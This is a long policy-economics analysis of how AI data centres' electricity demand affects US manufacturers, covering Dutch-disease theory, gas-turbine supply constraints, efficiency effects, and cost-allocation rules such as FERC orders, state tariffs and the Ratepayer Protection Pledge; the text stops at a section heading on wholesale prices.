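**Willingness to pay.** The view assumes that data centres will pay more for electricity than other industry can. Powell calls AI a "price-insensitive" bidder. Data-centre owners sell services worldwide at prices that can cover a higher electricity bill, while makers of metals and glass have thin margins. The Economist's *How America's AI boom drives growth* says interest rates and power prices do little to deter the big technology firms because they believe they are in a winner-takes-all race. The assumption is plausible because electricity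 is a small share of an operator's costs, though Powell notes that it depends on investors continuing to fund loss-making AI firms. A comparison of what data centres and smelters actually agree to pay could disprove the premise, as could evidence that regulators and grid queues, rather than the highest bid, determine who gets power.

A PJM spokesman told Reuters that developers can build data centres faster than anyone can build the generating capacity to serve them, in a story Inside Retail ran as *How are data centers driving up manufacturers' power costs*. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* estimates that the United States would also need about 8,000 kilometres of new high-voltage lines a year, ten times the current pace. The shortage already affects some factories. In a December survey of food and drink manufacturers, 52 per cent of those hoping to expand said their utility lacked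 the capacity to supply them, according to CUNY's *As data centers reshape US energy markets* (2026).

But the same shortages also delay data centres. Allianz reports that half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Powell's forecast of 30 to 40 gigawatts in five years may be too pessimistic, since it is about a third of the yearly pace he gives for the gas-plant boom of the 2000s. He suggests that falling 60 gigawatts short of the target could raise wholesale prices by 30 per cent or more, but offers no model for the figure. He also writes that US wholesale prices rose by 267 per cent in five years, but CUNY gives that number as the largest increase in areas near data centres.

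Manufacturers disagree about whether power will be scarce. The president of the Steel Manufacturers Association fears a lasting shortage, while the president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association accuses utilities of building too much on the basis of inflated forecasts. Either problem would raise factories' bills, the second because customers would have to pay for idle power lines. Paul Cicio, president of the Industrial Energy Consumers of America, a trade group, also blames the utilities, which he says want "the maximum amount of revenue" from data centres. Records of wholesale prices and new generating capacity can show whether supply is falling behind demand.

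Cicio warns that higher power costs can determine whether plants "can continue to operate". Reuters, citing economists and industry officials, reports that even a 1 or 2 per cent increase can strain factory owners. That claim is hard to believe for most factories. Where electricity is 2 per cent of costs, even Powell's 30 per cent increase would add only 0.6 per cent to the total. It would add about 10 per cent for a smelter, so the claim is much more plausible for the heaviest users.

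Belden Brick, a 141-year-old company in Ohio, shows how difficult single cases are to interpret. Its monthly capacity charge rose from $1,600 to $12,000. The company raised its prices by 4 per cent, but its profits still shrank. If the charge covers the whole company, the increase is about $125,000 a year. A 4 per cent price rise would recover that on annual sales of $3.1 million. Belden probably sells far more than that, so other costs or weaker orders must have reduced its profits too.

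Factories can also adapt. Inside Retail describes a plastics maker that may switch from grid power to natural gas and an electronics supplier that may run more of its production at night. Studies of how factories responded to earlier increases in power prices could disprove this premise for most of manufacturing but not for smelters. Separately, Cicio complains that some rules meant to make data centres cover their own costs apply to every large user, including manufacturers.

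The usual reason for expecting data centres to harm manufacturing permanently, as summarised by the Belfer Center at Harvard, is that manufacturers improve by producing, so an economy that produces less also learns less. A data centre may also take over a closed plant's grid connection, in which case cheaper power later will not bring the plant back. The evidence for permanent harm is thin. In the oil-rich counties that Allcott and Keniston studied, factories making tradable goods shrank during booms but their productivity did not suffer, which counts against the argument about lost learning. That result does not settle whether closed plants reopen, which the history of smelters that shut down would test more directly.

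Even if all four premises hold, manufacturing as a whole shrinks only if these losses exceed the orders that data centres bring. Those orders are large for some firms. In the first quarter of 2026, orders at GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, rose 71 per cent from a year earlier, and Caterpillar's sales of power-generation equipment rose 48 per cent, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

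## The view that supply catches up because compute is produced

The turbines that GE Vernova and Caterpillar are selling will eventually add to the electricity supply, which is the basis of a more hopeful view of the AI boom. Unlike oil, compute is manufactured, and people can build more of the power stations, transmission lines and chip plants needed to produce it. On this view, data centres raise factories' costs only until the new supply arrives.

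The argument that compute is "produced, not extracted" combines several claims, and some are much stronger than others.

### Booms outside oil and gas

The weakest claim is that Dutch disease cannot apply because AI extracts no natural resource. Corden and Neary write at the start of their paper that their analysis is "equally applicable" to booms that do not involve extraction, such as those in Ireland, Japan and Switzerland, where more advanced industries displaced older ones. Their model leaves out how fast a country should use up its reserves, which is the question where extraction matters most. A factory's costs rise when another buyer wants the same inputs, whether that buyer drills for oil or trains AI models.

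### If the power supply can grow

A better claim is that the inputs can expand. In the earlier example, a region's power stations could generate only 10 TWh a year, and data centres that took 2 TWh pushed the price from $50 to $78 per megawatt-hour. Now suppose that supply has an elasticity of 1. The price settles where generation equals what factories and data centres use together:

10 × (P ÷ 50) = 10 × (P ÷ 50)^(−0.5) + 2, so P ≈ $57

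| | Before the data centres | Supply cannot grow | Supply elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | $50 | $78 | $57 |
| Electricity generated | 10 TWh | 10 TWh | 11.4 TWh |
| Electricity left for factories | 10 TWh | 8 TWh | 9.4 TWh |
| Factories' yearly loss | – | $250 million | $67 million |
| Power station owners' yearly gain | – | $281 million | $74 million |
| Rise in an ordinary factory's costs | – | 1.1% | 0.3% |
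| Rise in a smelter's costs | – | 20% | 5% |

Almost three-quarters of the factories' loss disappears. The price stays at $57 for as long as the data centres keep buying, rather than returning to $50, because the extra electricity comes from plants that cost more to build or run. Even with an elasticity of 3, it would settle at about $53. The difference would barely affect an ordinary factory, but a smelter with a thin profit margin might still close.

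An elasticity of 1 may be reasonable over ten years but is far too high for next summer, so the argument depends on how quickly companies can build.

### How long new supply takes

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts of gas turbines, up from 100 gigawatts three months earlier (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The company shipped 3 gigawatts that quarter and signed contracts for 20 (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). It can make about 20 gigawatts a year, so the backlog equals almost six years of full production. Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 gigawatts and a wait of about three years. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that delivery times had stretched to five years and that the constraint was the supply chain, not demand or capital.

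The wait for complete power stations has lengthened too. A new combined-cycle plant, the most efficient kind of gas plant, took three and a half years in 2023 and five in 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in Oil & Gas 360 (2026).

Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in Jaffe's article that so much turbine capacity had gone to data centres and the United States that many other customers had postponed their decisions. A factory owner who wants a gas turbine to generate power on site has to join the same queue. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes AI companies generating their own power. This leaves more grid electricity for everyone else, but where the companies use large turbines, they take machines that utilities could have used to expand the grid's supply.

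New plants have become more expensive as well as slower to arrive. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, expects turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times their 2019 level. It puts turbines at 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which implies $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt for the whole plant. Utility Dive reports a recent six-month jump in turbine prices over the same range, but its figures look more like the cost of complete plants. Latitude Media's *Gas turbine prices are up and aren't going down anytime soon* reports costs of $2,000 or more per kilowatt for plants due in 2030 or 2031, compared with $1,116 to $1,427 for those due sooner.

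New supply can end a shortage without bringing back the old price, because customers would still be paying for these plants long after the wait is over. If a plant runs 60 per cent of the time and its owner needs 10 per cent of the capital cost each year to cover interest and repayment, an extra $700 per kilowatt adds about $13 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Where new gas plants set the power price, a smelter would pay about $185 more per tonne of aluminium.

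Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding. Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025, and Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the Italian company Ansaldo Energia is selling turbines in the United States again. Demand may also be levelling off. Wood Mackenzie expects orders to peak in 2026, and Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* describes a slower pace of new orders.

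But turbine makers have reason to be careful. Demand collapsed after the dot-com boom and left the industry with excess capacity, according to Utility Dive. GE Vernova plans to raise its output to 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, but an analyst quoted by Jaffe thinks this will depend on firm orders. Utility Dive expects today's demand to last longer because it comes from more kinds of customers. For example, S&P Global projects that gas-fired capacity in the Middle East will grow from 385 gigawatts in 2025 to 530 by 2035. Broader demand makes it safer to build turbine factories, but it also gives manufacturers who need turbines more competitors for them.

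The supply of transformers looks better. Most large ones still take over 12 months to arrive and the largest over 24, according to Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, but the firm expected factories to add almost 200 gigavolt-amperes of production capacity in 2026 alone. (A gigavolt-ampere is roughly a gigawatt of transformer capacity.)

Grid connections and transmission lines are slower. A developer can build a data centre in under two years, while a grid connection in northern Virginia can take up to seven, according to Allianz. Allianz thinks the generating capacity planned in the United States is sufficient on paper, though data centres could use nearly half of it. It considers the grid the main bottleneck. Solar farms and batteries need no turbines and are quick to build, but they still need grid connections.

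New chip plants take years as well. The IMF (2025) describes semiconductors as AI's second constraint after electricity. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

### Demand that grows in the meantime

Demand also grows while new supply is being built. Suppose new power stations take five years to build and the region's data centres double their use from 2 to 4 TWh in that time. That doubling is close to the growth the IEA projects for US data centres between 2025 and 2030. The electricity price after five years depends on what investors expected when they started building.

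| What investors expected | Generation after five years | Price per MWh | Left for factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres would stay at 2 TWh | 11.4 TWh | $92 | 7.4 TWh |
| Data centres would grow to 4 TWh | 12.8 TWh | $64 | 8.8 TWh |
| The initial price of $78 would last | 15.6 TWh | $37 | 11.6 TWh |

In the model, if investors build only for the demand they can already see, factories are worse off after five years than at the start, even though generation has grown by 14 per cent. If they instead treat the early shortage as permanent, they overbuild, and factories end up with cheaper power than before the boom. Turbine makers went through something similar after the dot-com boom. The model leaves out growth in the factories' own demand, which would make every shortage worse.

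Unlike power stations, chips have to be replaced every few years. If a chip lasts six years, an operator with 60,000 chips must buy 10,000 a year to keep the same number running. Demand for chips therefore stays high after the construction boom ends, but the replacements can use the electricity connection that the old chips had. If AI earns less than investors hope, operators could stop replacing worn-out chips within a few years, while the power stations and lines built for them would last for decades. Factories could then use that capacity, although someone would still have to pay for it.

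### Spending that comes before income

Defenders of the hopeful view can also point out that AI has not yet produced a windfall like an oil discovery. In Corden and Neary's main case, the better technology costs nothing, so the country is richer at once. They acknowledge in a footnote that real resource discoveries usually follow investment in exploration. Their model assumes that national spending always equals national income, so it cannot represent a long period of spending before the income arrives.

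AI companies are in such a period. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing infrastructure this year, or 2 per cent of US GDP. The money comes from the companies' other profits, from lenders and from investors, who could have spent it elsewhere. A large share goes on imported hardware, which does little to raise the price of American services.

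This should make the spending effect weaker than in an oil boom, but not eliminate it. Construction workers spend their wages now, shareholders can spend expected profits by selling shares, and owners of existing power stations receive a windfall as soon as electricity prices rise. If AI becomes very profitable, the rest of the spending effect will follow later. Corden and Neary add that the size of the effect would depend on how governments spent the extra tax revenue.

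Factories face competition for electricity from data centres whether or not AI ever makes a profit. The lack of a windfall also doesn't weaken Krugman's argument about interest rates, because companies that spend before they earn have to raise the money.

### Can efficiency hold down power demand?

The hopeful view also relies on AI needing less electricity for each task. A data centre's electricity use E is the amount of computation S multiplied by the energy that each computation takes, γ:

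E = S × γ

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added this formula to an established model of the energy system and ran it for the United States up to 2050. When they held γ constant, AI data centres used about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh, a tenth of the country's electricity, in 2050. When performance doubled every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity demand fell so low that they thought the result implausible and used it only as a stress test. Slower improvement reduced demand by much less.

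Growth in incomes could outweigh these gains. The researchers first assumed that demand for AI grows by 2.5 per cent when incomes rise by 1 per cent. Raising that to 3.5 per cent increased electricity use by about 150 per cent by mid-century. Varying how strongly customers respond to the price of AI services changed electricity use by no more than 5 per cent.

These elasticities are assumptions based partly on studies of internet services and Bitcoin, so the results are scenarios rather than a forecast. The weak response to price is still plausible because electricity is a small share of the cost of compute.

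Greater efficiency can even increase electricity use, a possibility known as the Jevons paradox. Suppose better chips halve both the energy and the price of a computation. Electricity use then rises if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41 per cent more computation and electricity use falls by 29 per cent. At 1.5, they buy 183 per cent more and electricity use rises by 41 per cent.

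So far, use of computation has grown faster than efficiency. The cost of running AI models has fallen 280-fold since 2022, according to Allianz, yet the IEA found that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that chips become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Together, these figures imply that computation almost doubled in 2025. Efficiency would have had to grow as fast to keep electricity use flat. This does not prove that efficiency caused the growth, since much of it would have happened anyway as AI models improved and more people used them.

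Corden and Neary's model allows for the opposite outcome. If new technology saves enough labour in the booming industry, that industry needs fewer workers at the going wage, and the resource movement effect reverses. The same would happen with electricity if chips became efficient enough for data centres to cut their total power use. Factories would then gain from progress in AI hardware, but in 2025 data centres' total power use grew.

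*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that governments should measure energy per unit of useful work, because total consumption doesn't show whether energy is being wasted or producing more output. That is a sensible way to judge whether AI uses energy well, but a nearby factory still competes with a data centre's total consumption, however productive the data centre is. ITIF also notes that data centres will account for less than a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, though local shares can be much higher, as in Oregon.

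### Compute as an input to manufacturing

Factories can use compute as an input, just as some of the factories that suffered in past booms used oil and gas. In Corden and Neary's model, a more expensive input acts like worse technology. By the same logic, a cheaper or more useful input acts like better technology, so AI could offset some of the harm that its power demand causes.

With power at $57, as in the earlier example, AI would need to cut an ordinary factory's other costs by only about 0.3 per cent to make up for the more expensive electricity. A smelter would need a cut of about 5 per cent, which is much harder because it spends most of its money on electricity and raw materials. The evidence on whether factories achieve such savings comes later, with the record of manufacturing since the boom began.

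Even large savings may not help local factories against foreign rivals. AI services can be delivered cheaply over fibre-optic cables, so a manufacturer in South Korea can use one that runs in Virginia without paying Virginia's power prices at its own factory. Factories near the data centres face higher power prices, so those that compete with foreign producers could lose orders even while AI makes them more productive.

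An exception is work in which machines need an answer almost instantly. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* gives the example of fast-moving manufacturing processes, which might need computing capacity close by, and a local data centre could then give nearby factories an advantage. But wider use of AI in factories would also increase demand for power. Gradient Flow's *The AI Data Center Backlash Has a Blind Spot* argues that more compute will be necessary if AI keeps spreading through manufacturing, medicine and other fields.

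### When a temporary squeeze does lasting harm

If supply catches up, factories that closed in the meantime might reopen. Whether they can compete again depends partly on learning by doing, in which producers become more efficient with experience.

Sweder van Wijnbergen's *The "Dutch Disease": A Disease After All?* (1984) examines this in a two-period model. The more a country's tradable industries produce in the first period, the more productive they are in the second. If the country spends its oil income early, those industries shrink and learn less, so they are less productive when the oil income falls. Each firm ignores the part of its learning that helps other firms, so too much industry can disappear if left to the market, which can justify a subsidy.

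Krugman added foreign rivals in *The Narrow Moving Band, the Dutch Disease, and the Competitive Consequences of Mrs. Thatcher* (1987). In his model, an industry's productivity depends on how much it has produced so far, and experience gained abroad counts for less than experience gained at home. A boom raises costs at home, and some industries move abroad. If the boom is short, they come back. If it lasts long enough, foreign producers gain so much experience that the industries stay abroad even after costs at home return to normal.

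An invented example shows where the threshold comes from. A factory makes a product for $100, and a foreign rival makes it for $104. Expensive electricity raises the home factory's cost to $105, so customers switch to the rival. Whichever factory is producing cuts its costs by 1 per cent a year, so the rival's cost falls below $100 after about four years. The home factory wins its customers back only if electricity becomes cheap again before then. If the idle home factory can cut its costs half as fast by copying its rival, the threshold moves to almost eight years.

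In 2026, the wait for a gas turbine is about three to six years, which is long enough to matter in this example. But the industries hurt most by expensive electricity usually have less to learn than younger ones. Aluminium smelters still use a process from the 1880s that producers worldwide understand. If a closed smelter stays closed, the cost of restarting it is a more likely reason than lost knowledge. Battery making and other young industries learn faster, and electricity is usually a smaller part of their costs. The learning argument is therefore weakest for the plants that data centres are most likely to displace.

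In both models the boom is extra income and produces no learning of its own. Compute may be different, since AI companies learn by building and using their systems, and the results can benefit other industries (spillovers). In the example with growing supply, data centres use 2 TWh and factories give up about 0.6 TWh, so compute would replace the lost spillovers if it produced about a third as much spillover benefit per unit of electricity as the displaced industry did. If supply could not grow, data centres would take all of their electricity from factories, and compute would have to produce as much spillover benefit per unit as the displaced industry did.

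A country that hosts data centres does not necessarily receive those benefits. TSMC gains most of its chipmaking experience in Taiwan, AI researchers often work far from the data centres they use, and their methods spread abroad through published research and freely available models. The United States is better placed than most countries because it has many of the leading AI companies as well as the data centres. It may also have less learning to lose, judging by the oil counties that Allcott and Keniston studied. Even if compute's spillovers are larger, they may benefit software, medicine or finance instead of manufacturing.

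## The view that the rules for sharing power decide the outcome

Data centres need new power stations and lines, and regulators strongly influence who pays for them. A third view of the AI boom is that who pays, and the order in which new customers connect to the grid, affect factories more than scarcity does.

The view is plausible because data centre operators can afford to pay for the power plants they need. At the IEA's prices, a 500-megawatt data centre costs about $22.5 billion. A gas plant of the same capacity costs about $1.25 billion at $2,500 per kilowatt, or roughly 6 per cent as much. An operator that had to buy the whole plant would probably still build the data centre. If regulators instead spread the cost over everyone's bills, factories would pay for part of a plant they did not need.

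### Who pays for a new power station

Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, use a simple model to work out who loses when a large data centre arrives. Generating a unit of electricity costs c for fuel and r for the power station. Before the data centre arrives, existing customers pay c + r and use all the capacity. The data centre then takes an amount Q, and nobody can build new plants yet. Everyone pays the same price, which rises until existing customers have given up Q:

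p = c + r + b × Q

Here b is the price increase needed to make existing customers give up one more unit, so it is large when they find it hard to cut back. They face the same pressure to cut back as in the earlier example of a region whose power supply could not grow.

In the long run, capacity grows by exactly the amount the data centre uses. The price returns to c + r, and existing customers use as much as before. Crampes and Estache conclude that existing customers recover their losses only if the data centre finances its own capacity.

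The model leaves out transmission lines, treats factories and households as one group, and assumes that new plants cost the same as old ones, which is no longer true of gas plants. The table therefore uses the region from the earlier example, where power cost $50 per megawatt-hour, but assumes that the data centre's 2 TWh come from a new plant whose electricity costs $63 per megawatt-hour. Of that, $33 is for the plant itself and $30 is for fuel. The table also assumes that factories keep using 10 TWh.

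| Arrangement | Factories' price per MWh | Factories' yearly bill | Added cost per tonne of aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre pays for the new plant | $50 | $500 million | none |
| A regulator averages the cost over all customers | $52 | $522 million | $30 |
| The data centre closes and factories pay off the plant | $57 | $566 million | $92 |
| The new plant sets the market price for everyone | $63 | $630 million | $182 |

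The best argument for this view is that the same power station costs factories anything from nothing to $130 million a year, depending on the rules. But even the rules that cost them nothing protect them only while the old plants last. When those need replacing, factories will have to pay for expensive new plants too.

Crampes and Estache also consider what happens when the parties negotiate. If a regulator fully protects existing customers, the data centre and the utility only have to divide the gains between themselves. If the regulator is weak, existing customers can end up paying so much that they would be no worse off without the deal. For a factory, that limit is the price at which the owner would close it or move production elsewhere. The model also supports turning a data centre away when too little of its value stays in the region to make up for the electricity that local users lose.

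Some evidence suggests that data centres bargain well. Crampes and Estache cite a Harvard review of 50 American rate cases, which found that existing rate structures and contracts let data centres shift some of their energy costs to other customers. They also cite an estimate that data centres in many Southeast Asian countries pay 7 per cent less for grid power than a typical industrial user.

### Minimum payments in Ohio and Virginia

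Utilities have to start building lines and substations well before a data centre opens, and some data centres never open. A minimum-payment tariff makes the developer pay for most of the capacity it reserves, even if that capacity goes unused.

Ohio's utility commission approved a data centre tariff for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, in July 2025. New data centres larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of their reserved capacity for up to 12 years, including four years to build up to full use. At a network charge of $100,000 per megawatt a year, a data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 would pay $8.5 million a year instead of $4 million. Without the tariff, other customers might have to cover the difference. Data centre requests to AEP Ohio later fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many were speculative.

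Virginia's regulator approved a similar tariff for Dominion Energy in November 2025, to take effect in January 2027. Customers sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 per cent of the network capacity and 60 per cent of the generating capacity they reserve. Unlike Ohio's tariff, which applies specifically to data centres, Virginia's applies to any customer of at least 25 megawatts whose average use exceeds 75 per cent of its peak, so it would also cover a new aluminium smelter.

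The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission, wants similar protection for the high-voltage grid. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large new users. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) cited "a host of urgent challenges" in serving them. Users of 50 megawatts or more would have to guarantee a minimum contribution to transmission costs, backed by collateral or other credit support, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. States would still decide how to divide costs among retail customers. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades.

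### Bringing new generation

A data centre that adds as much electricity supply as it uses, during the same hours, leaves the balance of supply and demand unchanged for everyone else. This can protect factories even in a wholesale market, because the existing power plants still set the price.

PJM tried to write this principle into its rules. Under its plan, new data centres could connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to be the first to lose power when the grid ran short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

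The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, instead rewards large users with a 90-day connection study if they pair their project with designated generating capacity. Some developers supply their own power without any such rule. Crusoe's 900-megawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, runs entirely on its own gas plant and batteries, according to the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026).

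### Charges on on-site power

Factories have long generated their own electricity too. In PJM, these users have paid transmission charges only on the power they draw from the grid, a practice called netting. FERC objects that they still rely on the grid if their generators fail, so other customers pay for lines that these users may need.

In June 2026 FERC accepted a limit of 50 megawatts on the demand that a customer can offset with its own generation at one location, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). A plant that generates all 80 megawatts it uses would pay transmission charges on 30 megawatts, or $3 million a year at the rate used above. The limit also makes it more expensive for a data centre to bring its own power, which the other rules encourage.

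Manufacturers asked for exemptions and got a partial one. The limit does not apply to some plants that produce heat and electricity together, if the factory they supply stops whenever the generator does. For example, a factory that needs the generator's steam would not suddenly start drawing power from the grid if the generator stopped. Arrangements with contracts in place by 18 December 2025 can stay under the old rules until those contracts end.

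### Places in the queue

The order of connection matters mainly to new or expanding factories, since existing ones already have their supply. PJM's independent market monitor wanted large new users to wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. RTO Insider reports that FERC denied the monitor's complaint. The proposal would have protected existing factories but made large new ones wait along with the data centres.

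None of these American rules moves factories ahead of data centres. The Southwest Power Pool offers fast studies to customers that can bring a power plant, which is easier for a technology company than for a steelmaker. The Netherlands has let grid companies rank requests by social purpose since 2024, but the ranking gives priority to hospitals, the police and housing, not to ordinary factories. In the United States, a rule that favoured factories by name might fail FERC's test for discrimination.

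Faster queues would help both groups. FERC thinks a connection study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. On 16 November 2026, PJM proposed to study large users and power stations together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. In June, FERC had already accepted a faster track for a limited number of new PJM power stations, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

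### Making data centres supply factories

Most of these rules are meant to stop data centres from harming other customers. Jake Higdon, writing in *ProMarket*, wants governments to go further and use data centre investment to rebuild industry. A state or local government would choose a site for an industrial park and offer a data centre developer a place there. In return, the developer would help prepare the whole site and provide more power than the data centre needs. Manufacturers could then move in with a shorter wait for a connection. Higdon also hopes that the mix of tenants would leave the utility less exposed if the data centre closed.

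Higdon does not estimate the cost, but it looks affordable. If a 500-megawatt data centre had to bring an extra 100 megawatts of generating capacity, enough to supply ten 10-megawatt factories, gas plants would provide it for about $250 million, or 1 per cent of the price of the data centre. Higdon prefers clean energy and grid upgrades, which would cost a different amount.

Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. As Higdon acknowledges, regulations in most places limit companies' freedom to sell power to their neighbours. The extra equipment would also have to come from the same crowded supply chains, and the park would do little for a factory 100 kilometres away that already pays more for electricity. Higdon has a professional interest in the idea as founding director of the organisation Advanced Industrial Zones.

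### The pledge, Congress and the voters

President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge applies the same principle but is not legally binding. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on 4 March 2026, according to the EPA (2026). Signatories promise to build, bring or buy new power supplies and to pay for the lines that deliver the power. They also promise to pay the rates they negotiate even if they don't use the electricity, and to make backup generators available during shortages, according to W.Media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*.

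Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*, report that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, joined the pledge on 23 July. The White House says the pledge now covers 80 per cent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. As evidence that the pledge works, the White House lists agreements between utilities and technology companies, such as one in Indiana that it expects to return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years. Unlike the pledge, such contracts can bind companies. The White House gives no figure for factories in any of its examples, and in the one from Louisiana it mentions only the cost of connecting Meta's data centre. A lawyer for a Californian consumer group told Boak and Daly that companies which signed the pledge were opposing state legislation that would hold them to it.

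A House committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act by 52 votes to 0 on 21 July. The bill would require state regulators to consider making data centres of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the new power plants and lines they need. States could consider the standard and still reject it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026). There is a Senate version, but the chair of the Senate energy committee said in June that data centre legislation was not a priority. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Davidson (2026) reports in *House committee narrows data center energy bill* that Frank Pallone, the House committee's senior Democrat, supports the bill but thinks it too weak, and has endorsed a national moratorium on building data centres.

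Some voters and states prefer to keep data centres out. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict them on ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). New York's governor had already ordered a one-year ban on building large data centres. A local ban leaves more substation capacity and water for other users. It does less to hold down wholesale electricity prices, because a developer can move to another county on the same grid.

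### Factories in the same rate class

Utilities group customers into rate classes, usually by size and type of use, and charge everyone in a class by the same formula. Manufacturers often share a class with data centres, Inside Retail reports. For example, a class might contain ten factories of 10 megawatts each and one data centre of 500 megawatts. If the data centre needs equipment that costs $60 million a year and the utility divides the cost by megawatts, each factory pays $1 million a year for equipment it does not use.

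Laws that protect households can make this worse. Florida's governor said a law he signed in May would stop utilities from passing data centres' energy costs on to homes and small businesses. A large factory is neither, so it depends on the regulator to charge those costs to the data centre.

Manufacturers also complain that rules written for data centres apply to them, and at least ten states have pending rules that could. The complaint is strongest for smelters, large steel mills and chemical plants, which can exceed thresholds of 25 to 100 megawatts. Many factories are far smaller. At PJM's capacity price of about $329 per megawatt per day, Belden Brick's monthly charge of $12,000 implies a peak of little more than 1 megawatt. The plastics maker Plaskolite pays $1.2 million a year, which implies about 10 megawatts. The cost of capacity hurts both companies, but their demand is well below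 the thresholds.

A separate class for data centres would answer both complaints. Ohio's tariff already singles them out. The House committee did the same when it narrowed its bill, which originally covered any non-residential user of 100 megawatts or more.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, wants all large users to be treated equally. It argued that the narrower bill would leave Americans exposed to the costs of growth in other industries. The argument has some merit, because a smelter and a data centre that draw the same power at the same place need much the same power line. But data centres account for far more of the expected growth in electricity demand, and many proposed ones never get built, so they create a larger risk for other customers. Exempting factories from costs they cause would subsidise them, though a government might still choose to do so to keep tradable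 industries.

The coalition also says that data centres are prompting overdue investment in the grid, and that power station closures and transmission constraints have also raised costs. If so, making data centres pay for their own equipment would remove only part of the increase in factories' bills.

### When there is not enough power

Better payment rules can reduce a shortage that exists mainly in forecasts. PJM's capacity auction for 2027–28 fell 6,600 megawatts short of what the grid needed for reliability, according to Certrec. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM planned an emergency auction to buy more, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction. The Department of Energy urged PJM to charge large new users for the plants and lines they need in *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for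 PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026).

Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimate that the emergency purchase could now be as small as 630 megawatts, down from 6,800 (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Minimum payments should make such forecasts more reliable, because a developer that has to pay for the capacity it reserves has less reason to reserve too much.

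But some of the shortage is real. During a heatwave in 2026, demand in PJM reached a record, and the operator asked some customers to use less power to avoid rolling blackouts. Charging data centres for a new power station does not make it available that summer, so some customers still have to use less, whatever the tariff.

Rules can still determine who loses power in a shortage. If data centres had to switch off first, factories could keep their supply, and the loss would fall on users of compute. FERC has rejected PJM's plan to impose this on new data centres that bring no supply of their own, but it wants PJM to offer voluntary contracts. Under these, large users with generators on site or next door could pay lower transmission charges in exchange for losing grid power first. PJM proposed to start offering the contracts in June 2029, and FERC has urged it to consider an earlier date.

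## How far data centres have raised electricity prices

Most of these rules are too new to have affected factories' bills so far. Economists disagree about whether data centres have raised bills at all. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure wholesale prices while others measure retail rates, which also cover the cost of the grid.

### Wholesale prices can rise while retail rates fall

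Suppose that each year a utility's lines and substations cost $300 million and its customers use 10 TWh. The grid charge is then $30 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre uses another 2 TWh and needs no new equipment, the $300 million is spread over 12 TWh and the charge falls to $25. If the utility has to spend an extra $60 million a year to serve the data centre, the total rises to $360 million and the charge stays at $30.

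The data centre also raises the wholesale price, which in the earlier regional example rose from $50 to $53 or $57, depending on how easily supply could grow. If existing customers keep using 10 TWh, adding the two parts together gives four possible outcomes for customers who paid $80 before.

| | Grid costs per MWh | Retail price if wholesale rises to $53 | Retail price if wholesale rises to $57 |
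|---|---|---|---|
| No new equipment needed | $25 | $78 | $82 |
| $60 million a year of new equipment | $30 | $83 | $87 |

Customers gain in only one of the four cases. When the grid has spare capacity, they break even if the wholesale price rises by $5.

### The effect on wholesale prices

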